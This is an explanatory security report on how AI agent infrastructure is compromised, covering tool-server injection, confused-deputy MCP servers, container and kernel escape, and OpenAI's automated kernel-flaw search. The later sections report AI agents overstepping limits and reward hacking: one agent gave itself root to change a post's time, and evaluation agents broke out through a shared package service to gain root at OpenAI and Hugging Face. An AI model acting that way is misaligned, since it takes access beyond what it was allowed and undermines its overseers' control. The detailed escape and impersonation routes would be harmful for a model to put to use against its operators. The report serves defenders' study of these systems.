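vLLM is a program that runs language models on a server. If a request to a video model contains a link, vLLM downloads the video and passes it to OpenCV, an image-processing library, which in turn uses a bundled copy of the video software FFmpeg. The faulty decoder was in FFmpeg. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* notes that the decoder bug has its own identifier, CVE-2025-9951, so a developer who reviewed only vLLM's code would not have found it.

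The decoder handled JPEG 2000 images, which can serve as the frames of a video. In the affected format, the decoder stores brightness at full resolution and colour at half the width and half the height. For a frame of width *W* and height *H*, it reserves *W* × *H* bytes for brightness and a quarter of that for each colour channel. A field in the file can reassign the channels, and the decoder obeyed it without comparing their sizes. Brightness data could therefore go into a colour channel's memory and overrun it by

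*WH* − *WH*/4 = 0.75 *WH* bytes.

With a frame of 200 by 100, the decoder would write 20,000 bytes into a space for 5,000 and overwrite the next 15,000 bytes. If those bytes include the address of code the program will run later, an attacker can make the program run other code instead. Operating systems make this harder by placing memory at random addresses. But vLLM returned error messages from an image library that revealed one of those addresses, leaving an attacker only a few possibilities to try.

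vLLM requires no login by default, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026) reports that requiring an API key did not protect servers, because one route processed the video before checking the key. The flaw has a severity score of 9.8, but it affects only servers that run a video model. According to OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk*, version 0.14.1 fixes the flaw by removing addresses from error messages and updating OpenCV. OX Security advises operators to switch off video models until they can update.

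This attack can succeed before the model produces any text. If an agent forwards a video link from a web page, the server decodes the video first, so the harness has no tool call to check yet. The attacker gains control of the program that runs the model and could then alter the tool calls that program sends to every agent it serves. Running the decoder in a separate sandboxed process would limit the damage from this bug and later ones in the decoder.

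### Fifty-three flaws in tool servers

These cases involve large, well-known projects. In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) looked for the same kind of mistake in MCP tool servers, many of them much smaller. They searched NVD for "MCP" in February 2026 and got 116 entries, 35 of which concerned open-source tool servers. They also searched the GitHub pages of 100 popular servers for security reports. The 25 formal advisories there overlapped with the NVD entries, but 147 ordinary issue reports yielded 18 more flaws, bringing the total to 53 flaws in 45 servers.

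| Type of flaw | Number | Taint-style? | Runs data as a command, code or query? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command injection | 27 | Yes | Yes |
| Path traversal | 9 | Yes | No |
| Unauthorised access | 6 | No | No |
| DNS rebinding | 4 | No | No |
| Server-side request forgery (making a server contact an address it should not) | 3 | Yes | No |
| Code injection | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| SQL injection | 2 | Yes | Yes |

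Shi and colleagues report that 43 of the 53 flaws (81%) were taint-style. Only 31 of the 53 (58%) ran data as instructions. Both figures cover reported flaws, so they don't give the proportion of tool servers that are vulnerable. Researchers may also report command injection more often because it is easy to recognise and demonstrate.

Maintainers had repaired 41 of the flaws. In 19 cases they replaced the dangerous operation with a safer implementation, and in 17 they cleaned the input. They removed the feature in three cases and isolated it in two. Four of the repaired servers were still exploitable. Markdownify, which converts web pages to text, had a tool that would fetch any address, including private pages on the server's own network. The maintainer restricted it to public web addresses, but a user pointed out that known tricks could still get past the check.

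The average repair changed 203.6 lines in 3.3 files, although a few very large changes may account for much of that. Repairs took 37.3 days on average. Unrepaired flaws had been public for an average of 92.3 days when data collection ended.

### Warnings in tool descriptions

Because repairs were slow, Shi and colleagues tried to protect vulnerable servers without changing their code. Each MCP tool has a text description that the model reads before choosing a tool, and only 7% of the 1,856 descriptions they collected contained any security guidance. Their system, SpellSmith, uses a tool's name, description and parameters to estimate its risks, then rewrites the description to list the risky parameters and the kinds of request the model should refuse. Before each call, a step called reflection also asks the model to reconsider whether the call matches the user's intent and whether the arguments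 look dangerous.

The researchers tested it with 792 malicious prompts aimed at real flaws. The table gives the share of attack attempts that succeeded.

| Tool description | Without reflection | With reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.61% | 2.19% |
| General warning about taint-style flaws | 21.63% | 0.67% |
| Warning about the wrong flaw | 9.89% | 0.17% |
| Warning about the risk SpellSmith identified | 6.69% | 0.04% |

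With both measures in place, only one of the 792 prompts ever succeeded. Most of the reduction came from reflection, which cut the rate to 2.19% even with the original descriptions. A warning about the wrong flaw worked almost as well as one about the right flaw, and better than a general warning, perhaps because any specific warning makes the model more likely to treat a prompt as suspicious.

The study does not show how many legitimate calls the model would refuse, because its two measures count only attacks. It tested only GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with prompts adapted from known jailbreaks, so newer models or attacks could give different results. The server also stays vulnerable to anyone who can call it without going through the protected model. SpellSmith is therefore a reasonable stopgap when nobody can change the server's code, but a successful code repair works regardless of what the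 model does.

### Old flaws with a new source of input

There is a good case that none of these flaws is new. Microsoft compares its Semantic Kernel flaws to those of early web applications that passed users' input straight into database queries. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *MCPGuard* that remote tool servers receive requests much as ordinary web servers do, so they are open to the same injection and unsafe deserialisation attacks. The fixes are familiar too. The case is especially strong for Langflow and vLLM, because an attacker can send the harmful input directly and the model plays no part in choosing it.

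Letting a model choose the parameters mainly changes who can supply the input. Developers of web forms know that strangers fill them in, but the developer of a hotel search tool receives a structured call from the company's own model and may trust it, even though the value could come from any web page, email or document the agent has read. LangChain's developers made a similar mistake when they trusted response fields that looked like the framework's own records. Wang and colleagues add that some tool servers skip validation to keep their tools flexible, which makes the misplaced trust more dangerous.

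Filters on incoming requests also become less useful. A web application can inspect a request for suspicious characters before processing it, but an agent may read an ordinary-looking sentence, and the dangerous path, address or command may first appear in the model's tool call. Developers therefore have to put the check at the point where the tool uses the value.

Attacks also become less predictable. A vulnerable web form accepts the same input every time, whereas GPT-4o carried out only 57% of the attack attempts in the SpellSmith test when no protection was in place. This helps defenders somewhat, but it also makes testing harder, because a tester who sees the model refuse may wrongly conclude that the tool is safe, even though an attacker can keep rewording the request.

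An agent can also give an attacker access to services that a stranger could not reach. Microsoft (2026) found this in a development version of AutoGen Studio, its tool for experimenting with groups of agents. A browsing agent only had to open a malicious page. A script on the page then connected to AutoGen Studio on the same computer and sent it the name of a program to run. AutoGen Studio required no login for this connection and started the program under the developer's account. Microsoft fixed the flaw before publishing the affected code as a Python package, so the flaw exposed only developers who had built AutoGen Studio from its source code.

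Microsoft advises developers to treat every tool parameter that a model can influence as if an attacker had written it. For the hotel search, that means handling the city name as carefully as text typed by a stranger, even when the agent's owner is its only user.

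## Tool servers and cloud accounts that act with too much authority

An agent can gain administrator access through a tool server even if no data runs as code and the operating system has no flaw. Tool servers often hold their own credentials, such as a database password, a cloud key or an administrator's login to a website. If a server doesn't check whether a caller may use those credentials, the caller can do whatever the credentials allow. A server with this flaw is called a confused deputy. The database or website behind it receives a valid login and carries out the request.

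A sound server first authenticates the caller, which means establishing who is calling. It then authorises the request, which means deciding whether that caller may make it. Let *T* be the set of actions the server's tools can perform with its credentials, and *R*(*c*) the set of actions that a caller *c* may perform. The server should carry out only the actions in

*T* ∩ *R*(*c*).

Three errors can give people access to all of *T* when they should have access to only part of it. A service account (last row) belongs to a program instead of a person.

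| Error | What goes wrong | Who can use all of *T* |
|---|---|---|
| No authentication | The server never establishes who *c* is | Anyone who can reach the server |
| Authentication without authorisation | The server knows who *c* is but never looks up *R*(*c*) | Anyone with an account |
| One shared service account | The system behind the server receives every request from the same account, so it cannot apply *R*(*c*) | Anyone whose request the server passes on |

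### Servers that let anyone in

CamoFox MCP is a tool server that lets agents control a web browser. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Camofox-Mcp package* (2026), its network mode limited how often callers could send requests but did not check who they were. If the operator had given the server a key for the browser program, the server attached that key to every request, so a stranger could control the browser without knowing the key.

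Ruflo, an open-source platform that coordinates groups of Claude Code and Codex agents, had the same flaw but exposed much more powerful tools. Every agent's actions pass through one component, the MCP bridge, which offers 233 tools for running shell commands, working with databases and managing agents. SecurityWeek's *Critical Ruflo Flaw Lets Attackers Spawn Rogue AI Swarms* reports that the default installation accepted connections from any network and required no login. An attacker could run a command with a single request. They could also read the owner's keys for AI models, start new agents at the owner's expense, and alter the stored lessons that shape the agents' later output.

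Those commands ran under an ordinary account inside a container, not as root. Noma Labs, which found the flaw, did not need to escalate privileges further because that account could already reach everything of value. The flaw, CVE-2026-59726, has the maximum severity score of 10, and NVD's *CVE-2026-59726 Detail* (2026) lists 3.16.3 as the first fixed version.

AI Engine, a plugin for the website software WordPress with more than 100,000 active installations, lets agents such as Claude and ChatGPT manage a site through MCP. It required a secret token, but Wordfence's *100,000 WordPress Sites Affected by Privilege Escalation Vulnerability in AI Engine* (2025) explains that an optional setting put the token into a web address. The plugin did not exclude that address from WordPress's public index of addresses that programs can use. Anyone could read the token there and then use the plugin's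 tools to make an account an administrator.

This flaw, CVE-2025-11749, has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. The setting is off by default, so the number of exposed sites was probably far below 100,000. The developer released version 3.1.4 on 19 October 2025, five days after receiving the details from Wordfence, a WordPress security company. The update removes the address from the index, but a token that someone has already copied still works, so site owners who had used the setting also had to change the token.

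### A subscriber who asks for an administrator's rights

Suppose a gardening club runs its website on WordPress with version 3.4.9 of the AI Engine plugin. Members register as subscribers, a role that lets them read posts and edit their own profiles. One member connects an agent to the site and asks it to make her an administrator.

1. The agent obtains a token through OAuth, a standard that lets a program act for a user without learning the user's password.
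2. The agent calls the tool that updates user accounts. It names the member's account and the administrator role, and attaches the token.
3. The server checks the token and finds it valid.
4. The server should now ask WordPress whether this member may change roles. Version 3.4.9 omits this step and accepts any valid token as permission to use every tool.
5. The tool changes the role, and the member controls the site.

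Wordfence's *AI Engine 3.4.9* (2026) records this flaw as CVE-2026-8719, with a score of 8.8. It affected only version 3.4.9, and the developer fixed it in 3.5.0. The member could also have sent the same call without an agent, so the server has to perform the check.

AI Engine had a similar flaw earlier. In versions 2.8.0 to 2.8.3, according to Wordfence's *AI Engine 2.8.0*, subscribers could also gain privileges through MCP. *R*(*c*) depends on the target as well as the tool, so checking the caller's role would not have been enough either. WordPress can host a network of sites, each with its own administrator. Lutra Security's *AI Engine 2.8.0* (2026) describes how, before version 3.6.1, the administrator of one site could take over any account on the network, including the network administrator's. The plugin checked that the caller was an administrator but not that they had authority over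 the target account. In October 2026 Wordfence listed another flaw, in versions up to 3.8.6, that let outsiders take over an administrator's account by registering their own program with the plugin's OAuth service.

Other WordPress plugins have treated a valid token as proof of elevated privileges. Lutra Security's *AI Chatbot &amp; Workflow Automation by AIWU &lt; 1.5.4* (2026) reports that the AI Copilot plugin did not link its tokens to WordPress users and treated every valid token as an administrator's session. Anyone could get a token through the public sign-in process. Wordfence's *MountDev AI MCP Connector for WordPress* (2026) reports that an outsider could register a program with the MountDev connector and receive a token that already belonged to an administrator. All these plugins used OAuth, so adding OAuth to a tool server does not necessarily restrict what each user can do.

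### One account for every user

Many developers give a tool server one database login and use it for all requests. This is easy to set up, but the database then applies the same permissions to an intern as to the head of finance, so only the tool server can restrict individual users. The database's logs also record only the shared login, so an investigator may be unable to tell who asked for a change.

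Langflow lets every logged-in user run code on its server, and its container included an administrative command that creates a superuser. CIRCL's *Langflow Vulnerable to Privilege Escalation via CLI Superuser Creation (Post-RCE)* (2025) describes how an ordinary user could run that command and then log in with full control of the application, including other users' data and stored keys. The command did not enforce user roles, although Langflow's web pages did. Langflow's developers may have assumed that only an operator could run commands in the container.

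The flaw is CVE-2025-57760. Checkmarx's *CVE-2025-57760* gives it a severity score of 8.8 and lists Langflow versions before 1.5.1 as affected. The score may overstate what the command added, because a user whose code runs with the server's rights could probably read the stored keys or edit the user database directly. Fixing only the command therefore leaves most of the danger. Langflow would have to run each user's code under a separate account or in a sandbox to keep ordinary users away from an administrator's data.

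On a cloud platform, permission to edit an agent can amount to permission to use the agent's account, because the editor decides what the agent does. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent*, reports that researchers needed only one edit permission to create a rogue agent on Google's AI platform. One compromised agent could then take over every other agent in the same project. A company that keeps a trivial agent and a powerful one in the same project would therefore have to restrict who can edit the trivial agent as carefully as who can edit the powerful one.

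### How a stranger could act as a ServiceNow administrator

A tool server can avoid the shared account by acting with the rights of the person who made the request. ServiceNow, a platform companies use for technical support and internal records, does this. But in 2025, a flaw in how it identified the requester let an outsider act as anyone in the company.

ServiceNow's chatbot accepts messages from outside services such as Slack. For each message, ServiceNow must check that an approved service sent it and which employee wrote it. The security company AppOmni found that both checks were weak in the connections ServiceNow had added for AI agents. The outside service proved its identity with a secret, but ServiceNow had shipped the same secret to every customer. ServiceNow then identified the employee by email address alone, without a password or second factor.

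By itself, this had limited use, because an attacker could send messages to a company's support staff in an employee's name but would not receive the replies. But the same connection could also start AI agents, and ServiceNow supplied customers with a sample agent that could create records in any table. Aaron Costello of AppOmni impersonated an administrator and had this agent create a new account with the administrator role. The agent asked for confirmation before each change, but it accepted the answer from the conversation that Costello controlled.

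An administrator is allowed to create accounts, so once ServiceNow had accepted the false identity, checking the caller's rights could not have stopped the attack. In NVD's *CVE-2025-12420 Detail*, ServiceNow scores the flaw at 9.3 and classes it as execution with unnecessary privileges. That classification describes the sample agent well but leaves out the impersonation.

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. Within a week ServiceNow had replaced the secrets and removed the sample agent. AppOmni argues that this fixed only one case, because customers can still build equally powerful agents and link accounts in the same way. It recommends requiring a second factor when a person's outside account is linked to ServiceNow, reviewing new agents before use, and switching off unused ones, since Costello could start any active agent, even one that its owner had never made available in a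 chat. This advice follows from the flaw, though AppOmni has a commercial interest in the wider warning because it sells a product that protects ServiceNow agents.

### Which flaws attackers have used

Public records contain little sign of real attacks on the five main flaws.

| Flaw | What an attacker needed | Evidence of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| AI Engine, CVE-2025-11749 | A site with the optional setting on | Two blocked attempts in 24 hours |
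| AI Engine, CVE-2026-8719 | A subscriber's account | None listed |
| ServiceNow, CVE-2025-12420 | The shared secret and an employee's email address | None known in January 2026 |
| Langflow, CVE-2025-57760 | A login and a way to run code | Demonstration code only |
| Ruflo, CVE-2026-59726 | Network access to the bridge | None on record, but attack code is public |

Wordfence's *AI Engine &lt;= 3.1.3* (2025) reports the blocked attempts, but only for sites that use Wordfence's firewall. They show that somebody tried the attack, not that anyone succeeded. For the later AI Engine flaw, Exploit Intel's *AI Engine for WordPress 3.4.9* reproduces a CISA assessment that lists no exploitation. The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence of attacks on ServiceNow's customers.

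CISA's assessments of the other two flaws are weaker evidence than they look, because CISA made each one on the day the flaw became public, before most attackers had time to act (MITRE's *CVE-2025-57760*, 2025; MITRE's *CVE-2026-59726*, 2026). OffSeq's *CVE-2026-59726* (2026) followed Ruflo for longer and still recorded no exploitation, but it noted that attack code entered a public collection in November 2026, 125 days after disclosure, making outdated installations easier to attack. Successful attacks of this kind may also go unnoticed, because they can appear in the logs as routine administrative actions under a valid token or an administrator's account.

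### Tool servers open to the internet

In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) looked for such weaknesses in tool servers across the public internet. A program called Petrel gathered addresses from eleven sources, including package registries, MCP server directories, internet scanning services and public logs of website certificates. It then tried to open an MCP session at each address. Four scans between 15 and 24 July 2026 confirmed 640 different servers. A second program, Corvus, tested 414 of them for problems such as missing logins, command injection and unsafe file paths.

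Padilla reviewed the strongest results by hand and wrote 68 advisories, 19 of which were public at the time of writing. The other 49 were still confidential to give maintainers time for repairs. In one public case, a tool would fetch any web address. Padilla pointed it at the metadata service, an internal address from which a cloud machine can obtain credentials for its own account. The reply took 11.9 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for an ordinary test. Padilla concluded that the server could reach the service and, by implication, the credentials. The delay supports the first conclusion better than the second, because Padilla chose for ethical reasons not to retrieve any of the service's data. The maintainer restricted the tool to a list of approved sites.

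The study's most prominent figure is that 380 of the 414 audited servers (91.8%) had an authentication weakness. Padilla measured the absence of OAuth, but some of those servers used API keys or fixed tokens instead, so the paper is wrong to sometimes call all of them unauthenticated. The third scan tested this more directly, and 106 of 464 servers (23%) offered tools to callers with no credentials.

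The way Padilla selected servers also inflates the 91.8% figure. Petrel confirmed a server only if it opened a session for an unauthenticated client, and Padilla excluded servers that returned an authentication error. This would have left out many servers with a proper login, so the share without OAuth among all public tool servers is probably lower. The sample is also small compared with the more than 21,000 public MCP addresses that Censys, one of the scanning services, had found in May. The study did not cover local tool servers, which may be the majority.

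Padilla also counted 687 tools, across the 640 servers, that advertised the ability to run shell commands without a login. The count relies largely on the tools' names and descriptions, and Padilla sent only harmless test commands, so it does not show how much each tool could reach. Some of the servers may have been short-lived experiments with nothing valuable behind them. Of the 464 servers in the third scan, 193 (41.6%) had disappeared three days later. Only 9 of the 41 that Padilla rated critical had disappeared, which suggests that the dangerous ones were not mainly abandoned tests. Padilla worked alone and had not yet measured how often Corvus raises false alarms, so the 68 reviewed advisories are firmer evidence than the counts of automated findings.

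Padilla blames the protocol's history more than individual developers. MCP began with local servers, where the operating system already controls who can start a program. Network connections came later, and the standard left OAuth optional. Padilla wants the development kits to require OAuth unless a developer deliberately turns it off. That would have protected Ruflo's users. However, AI Engine 3.4.9 would have met that requirement and still made a subscriber an administrator.

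### Whether agents choose the stronger tool

Excessive authority does more harm if agents use it when they don't need to. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested whether agents do this in 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with six tools, three with lower privileges and three with higher, and any of them could complete it. For example, an agent answering a question about a calendar might choose between a tool that reads only the calendar and one that can also open emails and files. Two AI models and then human reviewers checked that the lower-privilege tools were sufficient.

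Let *p*(*t*) be the privilege level of a tool *t*. Yang and colleagues call the choice of a tool *h* over-privileged if the agent has not yet ruled out some other sufficient tool *l* with

*p*(*l*) < *p*(*h*).

The weaker tools sometimes returned temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a failed connection. The agent had up to five turns to try again, switch tools or stop. The main measure was the share of tasks in which the agent made at least one over-privileged choice.

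Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of tasks. The highest rates were 64.9% for Qwen3-8B and 55.9% for LLaMA-3.1-8B, both small models. GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet stayed below 10%. Most models were especially likely to pick tools that used administrator rights or skipped a safety check, and least likely to pick tools that affected more users or systems than necessary.

Errors had a large effect on some models. GPT-5.2 chose a stronger tool immediately in only 5 tasks, but chose one in 13 after trying one weaker tool and in 35 after trying two. The measure counts all 53 cases equally, though an agent that has seen two weaker tools fail has some reason to doubt the third. It has much less reason to use administrator rights without asking, since a failed connection doesn't show whether the task needs them.

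Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce its over-privileged tool choices. One such method cut Qwen2.5-7B's harmfulness score from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Instructions to prefer the weakest tool that would suffice reduced the rate, but less so once tools began to fail. Yang and colleagues got better results by training models specifically on tool choice, rewarding them for trying the weaker tools first. Qwen3-8B's rate fell to 27.0%, and its scores on general tests changed little.

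The tasks were simulated, and real agents rarely have three interchangeable tools at each level, so the rates do not predict how often deployed agents overreach. The models tested are also older than the strongest ones now available. None of the choices was privilege escalation in the strict sense, because the agent was allowed to use all six tools. The results still show why a developer should not leave an administrator's tool in an agent's list and assume the model will use it only when necessary. Even after the special training, Qwen3-8B used a stronger tool unnecessarily in more than a quarter of tasks.

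## How limited code execution becomes root access

Most of the flaws covered so far let an agent go beyond its assigned permissions *P* to its ambient authority *U*, which is what its process could already do. Several, such as the injection flaw in Semantic Kernel, let an attacker run any command under the process's account. But that account usually has only ordinary rights, and the process may run in a container or a virtual machine. To get root on the machine, the agent needs another weakness that enlarges *U*.

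### What surrounds the process

Suppose the developer of `shop` moves the agent from a personal computer to a company server. The agent's commands now run under an ordinary account inside a container. The container shares a virtual machine with other teams' containers, and the virtual machine runs on a physical server. The agent installs software libraries from a package service elsewhere on the company's network.

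The user account is the innermost barrier. The kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces the account's limits, but it skips most of its checks for the root account.

The container is the next barrier. The kernel gives the container's processes their own file system, network and list of processes, and it can block them from using some of its functions. But the container shares this kernel with the system it runs on and with every other container there. A single flaw in the kernel can therefore let code bypass the restrictions of both the account and the container.

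A virtual machine has its own kernel, which runs on hardware simulated by a program called a hypervisor. An agent that takes over that kernel still has to get past the hypervisor to reach the physical server.

Root therefore means something different at each level.

| Where the agent has root | What it controls | What it does not yet control |
|---|---|---|
| In the container | The container's files, programs and stored keys | Other containers and the host's own files |
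| In the virtual machine | The kernel there and every container that uses it | The physical server and its other virtual machines |
| On the physical server | Every virtual machine on it | Other machines and cloud accounts, unless it finds their keys |

The package service, databases, cloud accounts and cluster managers lie outside all these barriers but accept requests from inside them. A cluster manager starts containers across many machines, and administrator access to it usually gives root access to all of those machines.

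Root access in a container does not necessarily give an attacker root on its host. A writer for Red Hat tried to break out of a container on OpenShift, the company's container platform, by exploiting a real kernel flaw. They got root inside the container almost immediately but never reached the host. The attempt shows that the outer defences can hold, but one person's test of one product can't show that they usually do.

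Root access inside a container can still endanger the host. By default, Docker gives root in a container the same user ID as root on the host. The kernel limits the container's root user by hiding the host's files and withholding some of root's powers. If another flaw exposes those files, an attacker with root in the container can often change them as root.

An option called user namespaces maps the container's root user to an ordinary account on the host, so a process that escaped the container would have few rights there. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* warns that this option may make things worse. The likely reason is that a process with root's powers in its own namespace can call parts of the kernel that ordinary accounts can't, and any of those parts may contain a flaw.

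### Weaknesses that remove a barrier

The simplest weakness is a program that runs as root without needing to. OpenAI describes an agent in training that had to publish a post showing a particular time, through a web page that had no way to set the time. The agent discovered that its browser had root privileges, used them to give itself root access, and then changed the time. Whoever configured the browser had removed the barrier between it and root access, which running the browser under an ordinary account would have kept in place.

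Exposed management interfaces are nearly as simple. The program that manages containers usually runs as root on the host and can give a new container access to any of the host's files. Developers sometimes let a container contact this program, for example so an agent can build and test its own containers. Any process that can use the interface then effectively has root on the host, even though all the software works as designed. DeepSeek Harness's control interface was a smaller version of the same mistake. Developers can prevent this by keeping the interface out of the container, or by putting a small service in front of it that accepts only the requests the task needs.

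The software that sets up a container can also contain bugs. Docker and the cluster manager Kubernetes normally start containers with a program called runc. In CVE-2024-21626, runc failed to close a handle to a folder on the host before it started the container's first process. If the container's working folder was set through that handle, the process began outside its own file system and could reach the host's files. Version 1.1.12, released in January 2024, closes such handles before starting the process and checks that the working folder is inside the container.

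Some developers confine code with a library instead of the operating system. Terrarium, from the AI company Cohere, runs a model's Python code in an interpreter inside a JavaScript program. In CVE-2026-5752, JavaScript objects available to the Python code kept links to the surrounding program, and the code could follow them out of the sandbox, much as the attack on Semantic Kernel followed links between objects. The JavaScript program ran as root in its container, so code that escaped the sandbox had root there too. A sound repair would remove the links, and running the program under an ordinary account would limit the damage from similar bugs.

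Kernel flaws are more serious because so many barriers depend on the kernel. Red Hat counted four major privilege-escalation flaws in Linux in roughly 14 days of 2026, all variations on one pattern. To save memory, the kernel lets programs share one copy of some data until one of them changes it, and mistakes in this sharing can let a process alter data it should only be able to read. Each flaw needs its own patch, which protects only the machines that have installed it. In July 2026, according to SecurityWeek, agents gained root on one of OpenAI's machines through a kernel flaw that was already public.

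### Multiplying the barriers

Defenders stack barriers because an attacker has to defeat all of them. Suppose that the account, the container and the virtual machine each fail 10% of the time, and that the failures are independent, meaning that one does not make another more likely. These numbers are illustrative, not measurements. The chance that all three fail together is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

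Independence does most of the work in this calculation, and real systems often lack it. If the package service can be reached from inside the container and has its own access to the rest of the network, a flaw in it offers a way around all three barriers. Let *a* be the chance that the barriers all fail and *b* the chance that the service fails. The agent gets out if either happens, so the chance is

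1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

The table applies this to several designs. All the figures are again illustrative.

| Design | Chance that the agent gets out |
|---|---|
| Three independent barriers | 0.1% |
| The same, but a kernel flaw with a 10% chance defeats the account and container together | 1.09% |
| Three independent barriers and a shared service that fails 10% of the time | 10.09% |
| Four independent barriers and the same service | 10.01% |
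| Three independent barriers and a service that fails 1% of the time | 1.10% |

Adding the shared service makes escape about a hundred times more likely. With the service in place, a fourth barrier barely reduces the risk, while a safer service cuts it by nearly nine-tenths. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, calls this general pattern an "OR-of-ANDs". An attacker must complete every step of a path, but any path will do, so the defender has to account for all of them.

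Repeated attempts weaken the calculation further. If each run of an agent had an independent 0.1% chance of escaping, the chance of at least one escape in a thousand runs would be about 63%. In practice, the runs are not independent, because a security hole in one run is probably also in the next. A company may therefore see no escapes for a long time and then many, once one agent finds the hole and others can learn of it.

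In the best-known case, agents under evaluation at OpenAI in July 2026 exploited flaws in a shared package service and gained root and administrator access on systems at both OpenAI and Hugging Face.

OpenAI's engineers had thought hard about the sandbox. In a conference talk reported by The Stack, a technology news site, Abhishek Bhardwaj of OpenAI argued for running agents in microVMs (small virtual machines) rather than containers. He also warned that models "might try to help you in an overzealous fashion" by seeking root. The Stack argues that nobody paid enough attention to the vulnerable bridge across the sandbox's perimeter. OpenAI has since moved its research agents into microVMs, but that alone would not have closed a route through a shared service.

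OpenAI concluded that every security goal needs several overlapping, independent controls. The arithmetic supports this conclusion, but independence is hard to confirm. Two controls can look separate and still rely on the same kernel, login system or stored key.

### 948 kernel flaws in one run

Running untrusted programs in containers on a shared kernel made more sense when new kernel flaws were scarce. A skilled person needed a long time to find one and turn it into a working attack, so defenders could hope that nobody would use one against an ordinary target. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, has largely removed that hope. It reports that an automated system found, confirmed and wrote patches for 948 Linux kernel flaws that let a local user gain greater privileges. The run cost $1.2 million in model use.

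*OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* (Leong, 2026) describes how the system divided the work among groups of agents.

1. Scout agents chose the parts of the kernel's code that most deserved an audit.
2. Analyst agents read those parts and flagged suspicious logic.
3. Triage agents tried to reproduce each suspected flaw in an isolated virtual machine.
4. Exploit agents tested whether the confirmed flaws led to root despite the kernel's modern defences.
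5. The system drafted patches for people to review.

Step 3 matters most for judging the result, because automated searches often produce long lists of suspected bugs that turn out to be harmless. Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) reports the numbers for each stage. The system examined 2,308 possible flaws and reproduced 1,724 of them. Its agents wrote 1,169 working attacks, and researchers grouped the variants to arrive at 948 distinct flaws. The test machines ran a standard version of Linux with its protections switched on. Each exploitable flaw cost $1,279 on average, including failed searches and patches.

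A July run with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had found 166 such flaws for $513,690, or about $3,095 each. The later run, three months afterward, found more than five times as many but cost more than twice as much, so it found about 2.4 times as many flaws per dollar. Developers had been repairing the kernel between the two runs.

Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, notes that OpenAI has not released the model behind the new result. That limits who can repeat it for now, but Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model also produced working privilege-escalation attacks on Linux without human help.

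All 948 flaws are local, so an attacker must already be able to run code on the machine to exploit them. That ability is hard for most outsiders to get, but a coding agent has it by design.

The result is weaker evidence about containers, because the tests ran on ordinary virtual machines and a well-configured container blocks some of the kernel functions that an attack may need. Perhaps far fewer than 948 of the flaws would work from inside a container. A flaw in a virtual machine's kernel also does not give access to the physical server beneath it. The average cost is a poor guide to what an attacker would pay, since an attacker can stop after finding one flaw.

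Even so, it is no longer safe to assume that a shared kernel will stop a capable agent. In the illustrative calculation, that means raising the kernel's chance of failure from 10% to close to 100%. The account and the container then fail together, leaving only the virtual machine, which has a 10% chance of failure.

Radar Digital reports that by the end of the ten days OpenAI spent on the run and its analysis, developers had fixed 61 of the flaws in the kernel, were preparing patches for 43 more and were discussing another 299 in public. If those groups don't overlap, the remaining 545 had no visible repair. Attackers can also use the public discussions to learn where to look before a fix is ready.

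The kernel may hold a limited number of old flaws that AI is helping developers clear, but no run has yet come close to finding them all. In the second of OpenAI's two runs, a stronger model found far more flaws than the first run had, even after three months of repairs. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, suggested in November that the worst of the "patchpocalypse" may be over, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026). But he was talking about the volume of patches reaching the project, which can fall while flaws remain.

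### Whether models use flaws unprompted

The agents in the July incident had been told to attack test programs, but not the package service or Hugging Face. OpenAI found that they were looking for the solutions to their tasks, a form of cheating known as reward hacking. The agent that made itself root to change the time on a post is in some ways stronger evidence, because its task had nothing to do with security.

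SandboxEscapeBench uses 18 tasks to test whether AI agents can escape from containers with known kinds of weakness. It measures ability, but an agent that can escape when asked may never try otherwise. The incident is also evidence of an inclination to escape, though it happened under unusual conditions.

One of those conditions was that many tasks may have been impossible. No model had solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another through the package service. Agents were more likely to join in the longer they were allowed to work. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent, and during training it had sometimes rewarded agents that reached an answer by tampering with their surroundings. Such tampering became more common over one training run.

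OpenAI had also switched off the filters, standing instructions and automatic review that it uses as safeguards in its products, because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. After the incident, it repeated the evaluation with a production harness and its instructions, and found that the rate at which models compromised infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also ran its reviewing model on records of the incident and found that the model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one.

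These results suggest that ordinary users face a much smaller risk than the incident implies, but they don't show how small. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and even a hundredfold reduction could leave a rate that matters. For example, if the change reduced infrastructure tampering from 1 run in 100 to 1 in 10,000, a million runs would still include about 100 cases. The hundredfold figure also comes from one evaluation, and a deployed agent faces other obstacles and kinds of task.

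The reviewer's result is even harder to interpret. An agent needs only one dangerous action to get through, so flagging most of them may not be enough. The reviewer also judged a finished record. In a live run, blocking the first action might have ended the attempt or led a persistent agent to try something the reviewer would miss. In the experiments by He and colleagues, a reviewing model approved a high-risk action because the harness had wrongly labelled it as the user's wish.

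In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, security engineer Horatau (2026) argues that the attention to the models is misplaced. Horatau describes the incident as an ordinary failure of isolation, in which OpenAI let every agent reach one shared component with network access. Browser makers have long assumed that their sandboxes will eventually fail and have planned for it, but in Horatau's view OpenAI did not.

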